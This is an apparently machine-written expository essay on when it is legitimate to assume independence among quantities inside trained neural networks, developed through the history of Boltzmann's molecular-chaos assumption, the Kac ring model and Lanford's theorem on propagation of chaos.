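# When Is It Legitimate to Assume Independence Inside a Trained Network?

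## What does it mean to assume independence inside a network?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, which its makers tune until the function does something useful, such as labelling images or continuing text. It is easy to run a network on one input, but usually too hard to calculate its average behaviour over all the inputs it might receive, because its internal quantities depend on one another in complicated ways. Researchers who attempt this calculation often treat those quantities as unrelated unless they know of a relation.

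In the nineteenth century, the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann also assumed independence in his work on the theory of gases. His assumption, called molecular chaos, was that the velocities of two molecules about to collide are independent, and people have argued ever since about what justified this. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (Christiano, Neyman and Xu, 2022) gives the velocities of air molecules among its first examples of quantities that one may provisionally treat as uncorrelated, and includes machine learning among the applications it discusses.

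### Layers, weights and training

The simplest kind of network, the multilayer perceptron, passes a list of numbers through a stack of layers. Each neuron in a layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight and adds up the products to get a sum we call its signal. The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function to the signal, very often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z), which leaves positive signals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. A ReLU layer with weight matrix W turns the list x into ReLU(Wx). The width of a network is the number of neurons in a layer, and its depth is the number of layers.

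Before training, the weights are random numbers, and this starting state is the network's initialization. Training then needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on a set of examples. The gradient of the loss tells the programmer how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and gradient descent moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

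W(new) = W(old) − η × gradient,

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Training repeats this many times. Since the gradient depends on the training examples, every step leaves some trace of the data in the weights.

### Independent and uncorrelated

The expectation E[X] of a random quantity X is its average over all the values it can take, each counted with its probability. The covariance of X and Y is

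Cov(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y],

which is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation r, which lies between −1 and 1.

X and Y are uncorrelated when their covariance is zero, so that the average of their product equals the product of their averages. They are independent when knowing one gives no information about the other, so that their joint probability is the product of their individual probabilities. Independence is the stronger condition. For example, if Z follows the standard Gaussian (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), then Z and Z² are uncorrelated because E[Z³] = 0, but they are not independent because Z determines Z². The two conditions coincide only in special cases, mainly when the quantities are jointly Gaussian.

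Cumulants make the difference between independence and zero correlation precise. They describe a distribution order by order. The first-order cumulants are the means, the second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and those of third order and above measure how far the distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero. If two quantities are independent, every cumulant that involves both of them is zero, whereas zero correlation guarantees this only for the second-order one, their covariance.

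### Three different claims

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) studies how large the random starting weights of a ReLU network should be. It assumes that the weights in a layer are independent draws from one distribution, that the activations entering the layer are independent of one another, and that the weights are independent of those activations. These are separate assumptions, and one can hold when another fails.

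The weights are independent draws at initialization because the programmer samples them with a random number generator. Training doesn't guarantee that they stay independent. *Approximate Gaussianity Beyond Initialisation in Neural Networks* (2025) compares weight statistics before and after training and reports significant departures from the simple Gaussian used at initialization, with larger departures in the later layers.

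Independent weights do not guarantee that activations are uncorrelated over random inputs. Suppose two neurons each compute a weighted sum of the same three inputs, which are independent standard Gaussians, and each of the six weights is set to +1 or −1 by a fair coin toss. If one neuron gets weights (+1, +1, −1) and the other gets (+1, −1, −1), the covariance of their activations is the sum of the products of matching weights, 1 − 1 + 1 = 1. Each activation has variance 3, so the correlation is 1/3. No set of tosses gives a correlation of zero, because three terms of ±1 cannot sum to zero. The correlation is 1/3 or −1/3 with probability 3/4, and 1 or −1 with probability 1/4.

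*An Analytic Solution to Covariance Propagation in Neural Networks* (Wright, Nakahira and Moura, 2024) gives the general rule. If the inputs to a layer with weight matrix W have covariance matrix Σ, the signals have covariance WΣWᵀ. Uncorrelated inputs generally produce correlated signals, because WΣWᵀ usually has nonzero off-diagonal entries even when Σ has none. With n coin-toss weights per neuron, the correlation between two neurons' signals is typically about 1/√n in size, so it shrinks as layers get wider, though the number of pairs of neurons grows.

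The remaining claim, that weights are independent of the data passing through them, also holds at initialization. As Kumar (2017) explains in *On weight initialization in deep neural networks*, the activations entering a layer depend only on the input and the weights of earlier layers, and the layer's own weights are independent of all of these. One step of gradient descent breaks this independence. In the two-layer network that Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) study in *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, the gradient contains the matrix of training inputs X as a factor, so the updated weights depend on X. To keep their analysis manageable, Ba and colleagues fit the second layer on fresh examples that were not used to train the first layer. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) says that training "clearly" violates the independence of weights and data, but finds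 that the correlation between them stays small under one common way of scaling the network's output with its width.

Keeping the claims apart also shows which of them a calculation really uses. He and colleagues wanted the variance of a signal y = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ. Write out its square and average:

E[y²] = sum over all i and j of E[wᵢwⱼ] E[xᵢxⱼ].

Splitting each term into the factors E[wᵢwⱼ] and E[xᵢxⱼ] requires the weights to be independent of the activations. When i and j differ, E[wᵢwⱼ] is zero because the weights are independent draws with mean zero. Any correlation between xᵢ and xⱼ is therefore multiplied by zero, leaving n Var[w] E[x²], so this step doesn't require the activations to be independent of one another. A ReLU removes the negative half of a symmetric signal, so E[x²] is half the variance of the previous layer's signals. The scale of the signals then stays constant from layer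 to layer if the weights have variance 2/n, which is the standard initialization for ReLU networks.

### Two averages

The cross terms vanished because the calculation averaged over the weights. In one particular network the weights are fixed numbers, so the average runs over inputs only, and each cross term becomes wᵢwⱼ E[xᵢxⱼ], which need not be zero. "On average" can therefore mean an average over random inputs with the weights fixed, or an average over random weights with the input fixed. Physicists, who face the same choice when studying disordered materials, call the first kind quenched and the second annealed.

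In the coin-toss example, the covariance of the two signals is exactly zero when averaged over the tosses, because positive and negative outcomes balance. But once the tosses have fixed the weights, the covariance over inputs is never zero, whichever weights they produced.

Most theory of random networks, including the textbook *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021), deals with averages over weights. A user who wants to know how often one particular network will fail needs an average over inputs. Results about one average do not carry over to the other without an argument. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety theory group, says on its second page that its average over inputs is "not to be confused with" the average over weights that is common elsewhere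 in the field.

Averaging over random weights cancels many terms, but it does not make neurons' signals fully independent. In *On the effect of the activation function on the distribution of hidden nodes*, Long and Sedghi (2019) fixed an input, drew the weights at random, and compared two neurons in the second layer. Their signals are uncorrelated, but both neurons receive the same first-layer activations. When those activations happen to be large, both signals tend to be large in magnitude, so their squares covary. For ReLU networks of width N, with weights of variance σ²/N and no bias terms, Long and Sedghi calculate the covariance of the squares as 5σ⁸/(4N). This contradicts an earlier published claim that the signals are independent, although the dependence shrinks toward zero as N grows.

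### Two neurons, worked through

To see how much error a wrong independence assumption can cause, let two ReLU neurons receive standard Gaussian signals U and V with correlation r, and let X = max(0, U) and Y = max(0, V) be their activations. A correlation of 0.5 is not unusual. For example, two neurons with four weights each, randomly set to +1 or −1, have this correlation whenever three of their four weights match.

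The average of a single activation is 1/√(2π), about 0.399. If the activations were independent, or just uncorrelated, the average of their product would be

E[X]E[Y] = 1/(2π) ≈ 0.159,

whatever the value of r.

The true average follows from a standard identity for Gaussians, Price's theorem. Applied to ReLUs, it makes the rate at which E[XY] grows with r equal to the probability that both neurons are on, that is, that U and V are both positive. Let θ be the angle whose cosine is r. The probability that both are on is then (π − θ)/(2π). At r = 0 this is one quarter, as for two fair coins, and at r = 0.5 it is one third. At r = −1 the neurons are never on together and E[XY] is zero. Adding up the growth from there gives

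E[XY] = [sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ] / (2π).

Cho and Saul derived this expression, up to a factor of two, as one of the arc-cosine kernels in their 2009 paper *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*. They averaged over random weights with two inputs fixed, whereas here we average over inputs with the weights fixed. The same formula applies to both because a signal is a sum of weights times inputs, and the sum is the same whichever of the two is random. An average over weights can rarely replace an average over inputs in this way.

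At r = 0.5 the angle is π/3 and the formula gives about 0.304, nearly twice the estimate from independence.

| Correlation r of the signals | True E[XY] | Ratio to the independence estimate |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.054 | 0.34 |
| 0 | 0.159 | 1 |
| 0.0625 | 0.175 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.304 | 1.91 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 3.14 |

The row for 0.0625 uses a correlation of 1/√256, which is typical for two neurons that read the same 256 independent inputs through random ±1 weights. A ten percent error on one pair may be tolerable, but a layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs, and the error in the total depends on whether the individual errors cancel or add up.

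Wright and colleagues derive a series for the covariance of two activations that shows where the error comes from. For these two neurons, the series begins r/4 + r²/(4π), so the error is roughly r/4 when the correlation is weak. If r is known, a line of arithmetic corrects the error, so assuming independence does harm mainly when correlations are unnoticed or impractical to track.

### What the assumption buys

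Tracking all the cumulants takes a lot of computation. The same layer of 256 neurons has 256 means, 32,640 covariances, and more than 2.7 million third-order cumulants for distinct triples of neurons. Assuming independence sets everything beyond the means and variances of single neurons to zero. Milder versions keep the covariances and drop the higher orders. Wu and colleagues use one such scheme, cumulant propagation, to estimate a random network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it.

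Assuming independence helps even more with rare events. Measuring by sampling how often a network does something that happens once in a billion inputs takes billions of runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, avoid this by splitting a language model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and assuming they are independent. They can then combine the first part from one input with the second part from another, so a thousand sampled inputs yield a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare output. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that treating uncorrelated parts as independent can bias the estimate when the activations are not Gaussian.

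The third use concerns how networks train. The recipe of He and colleagues keeps signals from exploding or dying out as they pass through many layers. They used it to train a 30-layer network that stalled completely under the older recipe they compared. Wu and colleagues trained a small network directly on their calculated averages instead of on sampled examples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They suggest the lower efficiency may be because their method has good guarantees only for random networks, not for partly trained ones.

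For a trained network, then, the random number generator is no longer enough of a warrant. The argument over gases and the more recent work on heuristic estimates offer five others:

- Persistence: parts of a large system that start out independent stay nearly independent as it evolves.
- Outside noise: small random disturbances keep destroying correlations as they form.
- Typicality: harmful correlations occur in only a negligible share of the possible states.
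- The initial state: the system began in a condition free of the correlations that would spoil the calculation.
- Default: independence is the reasonable estimate until someone finds a reason for correlation.

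## What did Boltzmann assume about colliding molecules, and what was the objection?

In an 1872 paper, Boltzmann tried to prove from the mechanics of molecules that a gas left to itself always settles into the velocity distribution that James Clerk Maxwell had already found. Brown and Myrvold (2008), in *Boltzmann's H-theorem, its limitations, and the birth of (fully) statistical mechanics*, trace the proof and the dispute it started. They note that Boltzmann introduced his independence assumption "with neither justification nor name". Maxwell had made the same assumption in 1867. In 1912 the physicists Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest named it the *Stosszahlansatz*, the assumption about the number of collisions.

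### Counting collisions

Boltzmann's gas consists of hard, round molecules in a container with elastic walls. The gas is so dilute that molecules collide only in pairs. It has the same density everywhere, and motion in every direction is equally common. Let f(v, t) be the density of molecules with velocity v at time t.

Take a molecule with velocity v₁ and ask how often it hits molecules with velocity v₂. Seen from the first molecule, the others approach at the relative speed g = |v₁ − v₂|. Those that will hit it within a short time dt all lie in a cylinder of length g dt. Its cross-section σ depends on the size of the molecules and the angle of impact, and its volume is σg dt. Boltzmann assumed that molecules with velocity v₂ are as dense inside these cylinders as anywhere else. Each cylinder then holds f(v₂)σg dt of them on average, and each unit of volume contains f(v₁) molecules of the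 first kind, so

number of collisions = f(v₁) f(v₂) σg dt.

Brown and Myrvold restate the assumption for pairs of molecules that are about to collide. If F(v₁, v₂) is the density of such pairs with velocities v₁ and v₂, then F(v₁, v₂) = f(v₁)f(v₂), which is the product rule for independent quantities. The assumption covers only these pairs.

A collision turns the velocities v₁ and v₂ into two new ones, v₁′ and v₂′. Mechanics also allows the inverse collision, from v₁′ and v₂′ to v₁ and v₂, with the same σ and g. The first kind removes a molecule from velocity v₁ and the second adds one. Write a for f(v₁)f(v₂) and b for f(v₁′)f(v₂′). Subtracting losses from gains gives the Boltzmann equation for a gas of even density:

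∂f(v₁)/∂t = sum over all v₂ and all angles of impact of σg(b − a).

The assumption makes the problem solvable because the current f then determines f a moment later. Exact mechanics would require the position and velocity of every molecule.

### Why H falls

Boltzmann then defined a quantity H, the sum of f ln f over all velocities. H is large when the velocities bunch together and small when they spread out. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (Goldstein, Lebowitz and colleagues, 2019) explains that −H is the entropy of a dilute gas, up to constants. By the second law of thermodynamics, the entropy of an isolated system cannot decrease, so Boltzmann had to show that H never increases.

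One collision takes a molecule away from each of v₁ and v₂ and adds one at each of v₁′ and v₂′. This changes H by

ln f(v₁′) + ln f(v₂′) − ln f(v₁) − ln f(v₂) = ln b − ln a.

Collisions of this kind outnumber their inverses by σg(a − b) per unit of time, so together they change H at the rate σg(a − b)(ln b − ln a). The two brackets have opposite signs whenever a and b differ, so this rate is never positive. H therefore falls until a equals b for every possible collision, which happens at Maxwell's distribution. This result is the H-theorem.

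The mechanics of a collision are the same forwards and backwards in time, but in the theorem H changes in only one direction. Boltzmann introduced that direction by counting both kinds of collision using the molecules' velocities before the collision, which he assumed were independent. If he had instead assumed that the velocities were independent just after a collision, collisions that produce v₁′ and v₂′ would occur at a rate proportional to b, and their inverses at a rate proportional to a. This would flip every sign, so H would rise.

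Brown and Myrvold, following the philosopher Huw Price, point out that Boltzmann gave no reason for assuming independence before collisions rather than after them. The choice seems natural because two molecules that meet have usually come from different parts of the gas, while two that have just collided have affected each other. But that intuition already treats the past differently from the future.

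### Loschmidt's reversal

In 1876 Josef Loschmidt, a friend and former mentor of Boltzmann's, pointed out the conflict with mechanics. If a gas can pass through some sequence of states, then a gas with all its velocities reversed can pass through the same sequence backwards. So for every motion in which H falls, there is one in which it rises. According to *In Praise of Clausius Entropy* (Weaver, 2020), Boltzmann himself sharpened Loschmidt's remarks into this paradox when he replied in 1877.

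The Ehrenfests' wind-tree model shows what goes wrong. The "wind" consists of point particles that move in a plane at equal speed, each heading north, south, east or west. They pass through one another but bounce off fixed square "trees", which turn them left or right. In this model, the collision assumption means that in each short time step, a fixed share of the particles heading in any direction turns left and an equal share turns right. Suppose that share is 10 percent and 1,000 particles start out moving east.

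After one step, 800 still move east, while 100 move north and 100 south. After two steps, 660 move east, 160 north, 160 south and 20 west. With further steps, the number moving in each direction approaches 250.

If we now reverse every particle, 660 move west. The particles retrace their paths, so one step later 800 move west, whereas the collision assumption gives 560. The assumption fails because of the particles that were deflected just before the reversal. Of the 160 now moving south, 80 are heading back to the trees that deflected them and will turn west, but under the assumption only 16 would. Counting the particles moving in each direction would not reveal this correlation, because it is between the particles and the trees in front of them.

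Brown and Myrvold make a similar point about gases. Some textbooks replace Boltzmann's assumption with the claim that velocities are uncorrelated over all pairs of molecules. That claim does not imply Boltzmann's assumption, because velocities may be correlated in the few pairs about to collide even when they are uncorrelated over all pairs.

Reversal shows that mechanics allows the assumption to fail, so the H-theorem cannot follow from mechanics alone. It doesn't prove that the assumption ever fails in a real gas. The assumption can hold, to a good approximation, in a system that has not yet reached equilibrium. Brown and Myrvold describe a 1991 simulation in which Rechtman and colleagues ran the wind-tree model 50 times, with 2,000 particles and 500 trees. The streams evened out after about 100 steps, and on average no more than 2 percent of the particles violated the collision assumption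 at any step.

### Zermelo's recurrence

The second objection rests on a theorem that Henri Poincaré proved in 1890. An isolated mechanical system with a finite range of possible states will, from almost every starting state, eventually return arbitrarily close to where it began. In the proof, the states in some region that never return to it form a set that moves over time without changing volume, and no two of its positions can overlap. Infinitely many separate copies of equal volume cannot fit into a finite space, so the set's volume must be zero.

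Poincaré used his theorem against the theory of gases in 1893, and Ernst Zermelo did so in more detail in 1896. If the gas returns to its starting state, H must return to its starting value, so the collision assumption cannot hold forever. This objection is stronger than Loschmidt's, which left open the possibility that real gases happen to satisfy the assumption at all times. It also assumes less, since Poincaré's theorem does not require the laws of motion to be reversible. Brown and Myrvold point out that the theorem allows a set of exceptions with zero volume, and that dismissing them requires assuming that a set of zero volume is also improbable, which goes beyond mechanics.

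Boltzmann answered that a recurrence would take far too long for anyone to observe. Under a further condition on the dynamics, the average time a system takes to return to a region is inversely proportional to the region's share of all possible states. For 100 molecules that start in the left half of a box, that share is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰, and it is far smaller for a real gas, which has vastly more molecules. Baldovin, Caprini and Vulpiani (2019), in *Irreversibility and typicality*, hold that this resolves Zermelo's objection for macroscopic systems. But Boltzmann's answer gives up the claim that H always falls.

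### Burbury's condition and Boltzmann's replies

British physicists took up the problem again in 1894, after Edward Culverwell asked in *Nature*, "Will some one say exactly what the H theorem proves?" The most useful answer came from Samuel Burbury, a barrister and amateur mathematical physicist. He traced the theorem to an assumption he called condition A, which says that after two molecules collide, all directions of their relative velocity are equally probable, whatever its direction was before. Condition A differs slightly from Boltzmann's assumption, but Boltzmann thought they were the same, and Burbury later conflated them too.

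Burbury showed that condition A can hold for both a motion and its reverse only if the gas is already in equilibrium. The theorem therefore never predicts that H falls in both directions of time, which would be a contradiction. But this doesn't explain why the condition should hold in the forward direction, or why it should continue to hold. Burbury suggested that disturbances from outside the gas keep restoring the condition. By 1901 even he had lost confidence, and he wrote to a colleague that "we are in a vicious circle", because the only evidence for the assumption was the result that physicists derived from it.

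Boltzmann rejected the appeal to outside disturbances. In 1895 he argued that a very large gas maintains the condition by itself, with high probability, provided that molecules travel much further between collisions than the distance to their nearest neighbours. Each collision then brings together molecules from distant parts of the gas. This is the earliest version of the persistence argument, and Boltzmann gave no proof of it.

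Boltzmann's broader reply, first given in 1877, was to weaken the theorem. He now wrote that a fall in H could "never be proved from the equations of motion alone". The fall was only overwhelmingly probable, because far more arrangements of the molecules correspond to equilibrium than to anything else. Similarly, of all the ways 100 coins can land, one has 100 heads and about 10²⁹ have exactly 50.

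Historians disagree about how completely Boltzmann changed his mind. Brown and Myrvold see a sharp break in 1877, while Weaver disputes the usual story that Boltzmann then abandoned his mechanical approach.

Whatever Boltzmann intended, the counting argument does not answer Loschmidt's objection. Zermelo observed that probability has nothing to do with the direction of time. If equilibrium is overwhelmingly probable, then a gas that is out of equilibrium now was probably closer to it a moment ago and will probably be closer to it a moment from now. To distinguish the past from the future, one has to add a claim about how things began, which physicists now call the Past Hypothesis. In 1908 Max Planck made the related complaint that probability can identify the most probable state, but mechanics has to determine what follows from an improbable one.

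### A ring of a thousand balls

Nobody can solve the mechanics of a real gas exactly and compare the answer with Boltzmann's. In 1956 the mathematician Mark Kac proposed a toy system simple enough to allow this comparison. Gottwald and Oliver (2009) introduce it carefully in *Boltzmann's Dilemma*.

A ring has 1,000 equally spaced places, each holding a black ball, and 100 of the 1,000 edges between neighbouring places are marked. At each step every ball moves one place clockwise, and a ball that crosses a marked edge switches between black and white. The same edges stay marked throughout. The rule involves no chance, and moving the balls anticlockwise reverses it exactly.

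Let D be the number of black balls minus the number of white ones. To calculate the next D one must know how many black and how many white balls stand in front of a marker, and D itself doesn't contain that information. The counterpart of Boltzmann's assumption is that colour and markers are independent, so that 10 percent of the balls of each colour stand in front of one. A tenth of the black balls then turn white and a tenth of the white balls turn black, which gives

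D(t + 1) = D(t) − 2 × 0.1 × D(t) = 0.8 D(t).

If the assumption holds at every step, D(t) = 1000 × 0.8ᵗ. D falls to about 107 after 10 steps and below 1 after 31, and never rises again.

The real ring does return to all black after 1,000 steps. By then every ball has gone round once and crossed each of the 100 markers, so it has changed colour an even number of times. With an odd number of markers, such as 99 or 101, the balls would all be white after 1,000 steps and black again after 2,000, which is the longest any ring of this size can take.

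Until then, the prediction's accuracy depends on where the markers are. The table compares the prediction with the results for three ways of placing them. For random placement, the table gives the average and standard deviation over all arrangements.

| Steps | Independence at every step | Markers placed at random | A marker on every tenth edge | Markers on 100 edges in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
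| 1 | 800 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 2 | 640 | 640 ± 11 | 600 | 996 |
| 5 | 328 | 326 ± 39 | 0 | 800 |
| 10 | 107 | 105 ± 60 | −1000 | 980 |
| 20 | 12 | 10 ± 67 | 1000 | 960 |
| 990 | 0 | 105 ± 60 | −1000 | 980 |
| 1000 | 0 | 1000 | 1000 | 1000 |

For random markers, the prediction tracks D for about a dozen steps. After that, the predicted value is smaller than the scatter, and we can say only that black and white are roughly balanced. This holds for most of the lap, but over the last dozen steps or so the ring unmixes. If the number of markers is even and the ring starts all black, D repeats its earlier values exactly in reverse order, so its value after 990 steps equals its value after 10.

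The prediction soon fails for regular arrangements. With a marker on every tenth edge, each ball crosses exactly one marker in 10 steps, so all the balls are then white, while the predicted mix still has a small black majority. *Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws* (Bricmont, 2019) gives a similar example, in which the ring has a marker on every second edge and repeats itself every four steps. Such arrangements are rare. Bricmont reports Kac's result that, for any fixed number of steps, the share of arrangements that depart noticeably from the prediction shrinks to zero in proportion to 1/√N as the number of places in the ring, N, grows. Kac had in mind about 10²³ places and a million steps.

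A larger ring also takes longer to return to its starting state, but no longer to mix. With a tenth of the edges marked, D shrinks to about a third of its value in five steps, whatever the size of the ring, but the return takes at least N steps unless the markers form a repeating pattern. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) gives this difference in timescales as the answer to Zermelo's objection, for both the ring and a gas.

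### Once, or at every step

The assumption works early in the lap because a ball's colour depends only on the edges behind it. If the markers lie at random, those edges give almost no information about the edges ahead. That changes near the end of the lap. After 999 steps, 100 balls are white. Each of them has crossed an odd number of markers, and since the total number of markers is even, the one edge it has yet to cross must carry a marker. All 100 white balls are therefore in front of a marker, whereas only 10 would be if colour and markers were independent.

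Reversing the motion reveals the same kind of correlation much sooner. If a ring with random markers runs for 10 steps and then turns anticlockwise, each ball goes back over the edges that determined its colour, and after 10 more steps all the balls are black. Assuming independence for those 10 steps would instead predict that D falls from about 107 to 12.

Averaging over many rings can hide all this. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (Chakraborty, 2026) calculates the average of D when each edge independently gets a marker at random. The average follows 0.8ᵗ throughout the first lap and climbs back to its starting value only during the second. Yet after 1,000 steps no ring is mixed. Rings with an even number of markers are entirely black, those with an odd number are entirely white, and the two kinds cancel in the average. An average over random weights can likewise be accurate for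 a collection of networks but wrong for every network in it.

The ring separates two assumptions that are easy to confuse. The first is that somebody placed the markers without regard to the colours of the balls. This concerns only the start, and the rule of motion determines everything afterwards, including the return. The second is that colours and markers are independent at every step. Over one lap this amounts to a thousand assumptions, which cannot all be true because together they contradict the rule of motion.

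To make them all true, one would have to change the system by drawing new markers before every step. *Irreversibility and randomness* (2025) mentions such a variant, in which markers keep appearing and disappearing at random. In that variant, 0.8ᵗ is the correct average at every step, because no ball meets the same set of markers twice.

The same distinction applies to neural networks. A random number generator makes a network's weights independent at initialization, but a calculation that treats them as independent after every training step makes a new assumption each time. For that to be legitimate, someone has to show that the initial independence persists during training, at least for a while. Boltzmann never proved the equivalent for a gas. Oscar Lanford gave the first proof in the 1970s, for a very dilute gas and a very short time.

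## If molecules start out independent, do they stay so?

In 1956 Kac, who devised the ring of balls, also gave this question a precise form. He asked for slightly less than full independence, because molecules in an isolated gas cannot have that. Suppose N identical molecules share a fixed total energy. The energies of N − 1 of them then determine the energy of the last. Since the total never varies, its variance is zero:

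N Var + N(N − 1) Cov = 0,

where Var is the variance of one molecule's energy and Cov is the covariance of two. The correlation between any two energies is therefore −1/(N − 1). For a thousand molecules this is about −0.001, and it vanishes as N grows.

Kac's condition concerns small groups of molecules. Write z for the position and velocity of a molecule, f(z, t) for the density of single molecules at time t, and f_k for the joint density of k molecules. A gas is chaotic at time t if, for every fixed k,

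f_k(z₁, …, z_k, t) − f(z₁, t) × … × f(z_k, t) → 0 as N → ∞.

*Irreversibility and randomness* measures this difference by summing its absolute value over all possible states. Propagation of chaos means that a gas that satisfies the condition at time 0 also satisfies it later. Since k stays fixed while N grows, the condition does not rule out correlations in groups that make up a sizeable share of the gas.

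Even the case k = 2 has an important consequence. Let p be the probability that a given molecule is in some region, such as the left half of a box, and p₂ the probability that two given molecules are both there. Over random starting states, the share of molecules in the region has variance

p(1 − p)/N + (1 − 1/N)(p₂ − p²).

If p₂ approaches p² as N grows, this variance goes to zero, and nearly every individual gas behaves like the average. The ring does not meet this condition after a full lap.

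Kac proved propagation of chaos for a simplified gas in which random pairs of molecules collide and scatter in random ways. In a gas that obeys mechanics, the next collision depends on where earlier collisions sent the molecules, which makes propagation of chaos much harder to prove.

### How collisions create correlations

The rate of collisions depends on pairs of molecules at the point of contact, so the equation for single molecules contains the density of pairs:

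∂f/∂t + v · ∇f = C f₂.

The term v · ∇f accounts for free motion, and C adds up the gains and losses from collisions. The equation for f₂ contains f₃, because f₂ changes whenever one of the pair hits a third molecule, and so on up to N. This chain of equations, called the BBGKY hierarchy after Bogoliubov, Born, Green, Kirkwood and Yvon, is exact but as hard to solve as the original mechanics. Replacing f₂ with f × f in the first equation cuts the chain and gives the Boltzmann equation, provided we do so for velocities before a collision, as Boltzmann did.

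Two molecules that have just collided are strongly correlated, since they move apart from the same place with velocities that the collision determined jointly. This correlation doesn't make the Boltzmann equation less accurate unless the two molecules meet again, which mathematicians call a recollision.

A rough estimate shows why recollisions are rare. For two molecules to meet again, at least one must first bounce off something else. Suppose this happens when they are a distance r apart and the bounce sends the molecule in a random direction. Molecules of diameter ε touch when their centres are ε apart, so the target covers a fraction ε²/(4r²) of all directions. If molecules typically travel 1,000 diameters between collisions, the chance of a hit from that distance is 1 in 4 million. An earlier bounce is more likely to lead to a hit, but early bounces are unlikely. Summed over all distances,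 the chance of a recollision is about 1 in 4,000, and it shrinks in proportion to the diameter.

Molecules can also become correlated through others. A molecule's history consists of the molecules it has hit, the molecules those had hit before, and so on. Two molecules about to collide are independent if their histories have no molecule in common. The mean free time is the average time between a molecule's collisions. By another rough count, a history contains about eᵗ molecules after t mean free times, so among N molecules, two histories share about e²ᵗ/N. With 10²⁰ molecules, this is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ after five mean free times and reaches 1 only after about 23.

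The literature on gases does not discuss neural networks, but the closest counterpart of a recollision in a network would be a signal that passes twice through the same weights. The network would then have to be wide enough to make the effect of these repeated passes negligible, just as a gas has to be dilute enough to make the effect of recollisions negligible.

### Lanford's theorem

Lanford's theorem of 1975 makes this reasoning rigorous in a limit that Harold Grad had identified in the 1950s. The number of molecules N grows and their diameter ε shrinks while Nε² stays fixed. With 100 times as many molecules of a tenth of the diameter, each molecule still collides about as often, but together they fill a tenth as much space, and the fraction of the volume they fill goes to zero in the limit.

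In the simplest version, the molecules' positions and velocities at time 0 are independent draws from one density f₀, except that molecules may not overlap. Very high speeds must also be extremely rare. Lanford proved that, for a short time, the density f converges to the solution of the Boltzmann equation that starts from f₀, and the joint densities converge to products. Volchan (2006), in *Probability as typicality*, stresses that this result describes the vast majority of individual starting states, not just their average.

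The proof expresses f as a sum over all possible collision histories. It shows that the sum converges and that histories with recollisions contribute nothing in the limit. The remaining terms match those of a similar sum for the Boltzmann equation one by one. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) also shows that, for short times, the difference between f₂ and f × f, added up over all states, is at most of order 1/N. Since each molecule has N − 1 potential partners, this means it is correlated with only a few of them, however large the gas.

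The theorem applies only while the sum converges. Volchan puts this limit at about a fifth of a mean free path, when roughly four out of five molecules have not yet collided. At room temperature and atmospheric pressure, a molecule travels that far in well under a billionth of a second.

This restriction comes from the method of proof. To show that the sum converges, Lanford used an estimate that leaves out the partial cancellation between gains and losses from collisions. Bodineau and colleagues compare this, with admitted exaggeration, to solving df/dt = f². The solution is f(0)/(1 − f(0)t), which becomes infinite at t = 1/f(0).

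### Extending the theorem to long times

For almost fifty years, mathematicians could extend Lanford's result to longer times only in special cases, such as extremely sparse gases or gases at equilibrium. Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, explain why one cannot simply apply Lanford's argument for a short time and then start again from the new state if all one knows about that state is that its correlations are small.

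Small correlations at time τ are not enough to guarantee that a gas obeys the Boltzmann equation until time 2τ. Reversing every velocity at time τ leaves the correlations the same size, but the gas then retraces its path to its starting state and H rises. H cannot rise under the Boltzmann equation. A proof that the equation holds until 2τ therefore has to track which molecules are correlated and which collisions correlated them.

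Deng and colleagues divide the time into short layers. At the end of each layer they split the joint densities into an independent part and cumulants, which measure the remaining correlation within each group of molecules. They show that the independent part stays close to the Boltzmann solution, and they trace only the cumulants back through the earlier layers to time 0. Each additional recollision multiplies the number of possible histories by a power of log(1/ε) and the contribution of each history by a power of ε. The product of these two factors shrinks with ε, so the cumulants vanish in the limit. Bounding the contribution of each history is the hardest part of the proof, because in a tangle of collisions one recollision can make several others unavoidable.

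The result holds for as long as the Boltzmann equation has a sufficiently smooth solution. For a gas of finite size, though, the time the proof covers can grow only about as fast as log log(1/ε) as the molecules shrink, and the error bound applies to groups of up to log(1/ε) molecules. The table shows how slowly these quantities grow when Nε² = 1.

| Molecules N | Diameter ε | Nε³ | log(1/ε) | log log(1/ε) |
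|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻² | 10⁻² | 4.6 | 1.5 |
| 10⁸ | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | 9.2 | 2.2 |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 23 | 3.1 |

The last column shows a rate of growth with unknown constants, not a number of mean free times. Deng and colleagues do not think this rate is the best possible and suggest log(1/ε) as a target. That is also when two histories first share a molecule, by the rough count above.

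### Hilbert's sixth problem

In 1900 David Hilbert asked mathematicians to derive the laws of continuous matter from the motion of atoms, with Boltzmann's theory as the intermediate step. In *Hilbert's sixth problem*, Deng, Hani and Ma (2025) extend their theorem to a periodic box, where a molecule that leaves through one side comes back through the opposite one. This required new arguments because a few molecules in such a box can collide any number of times, whereas in open space they eventually fly apart. They let the collision rate go to infinity and obtain standard equations of fluid flow, including the incompressible Navier–Stokes equations.

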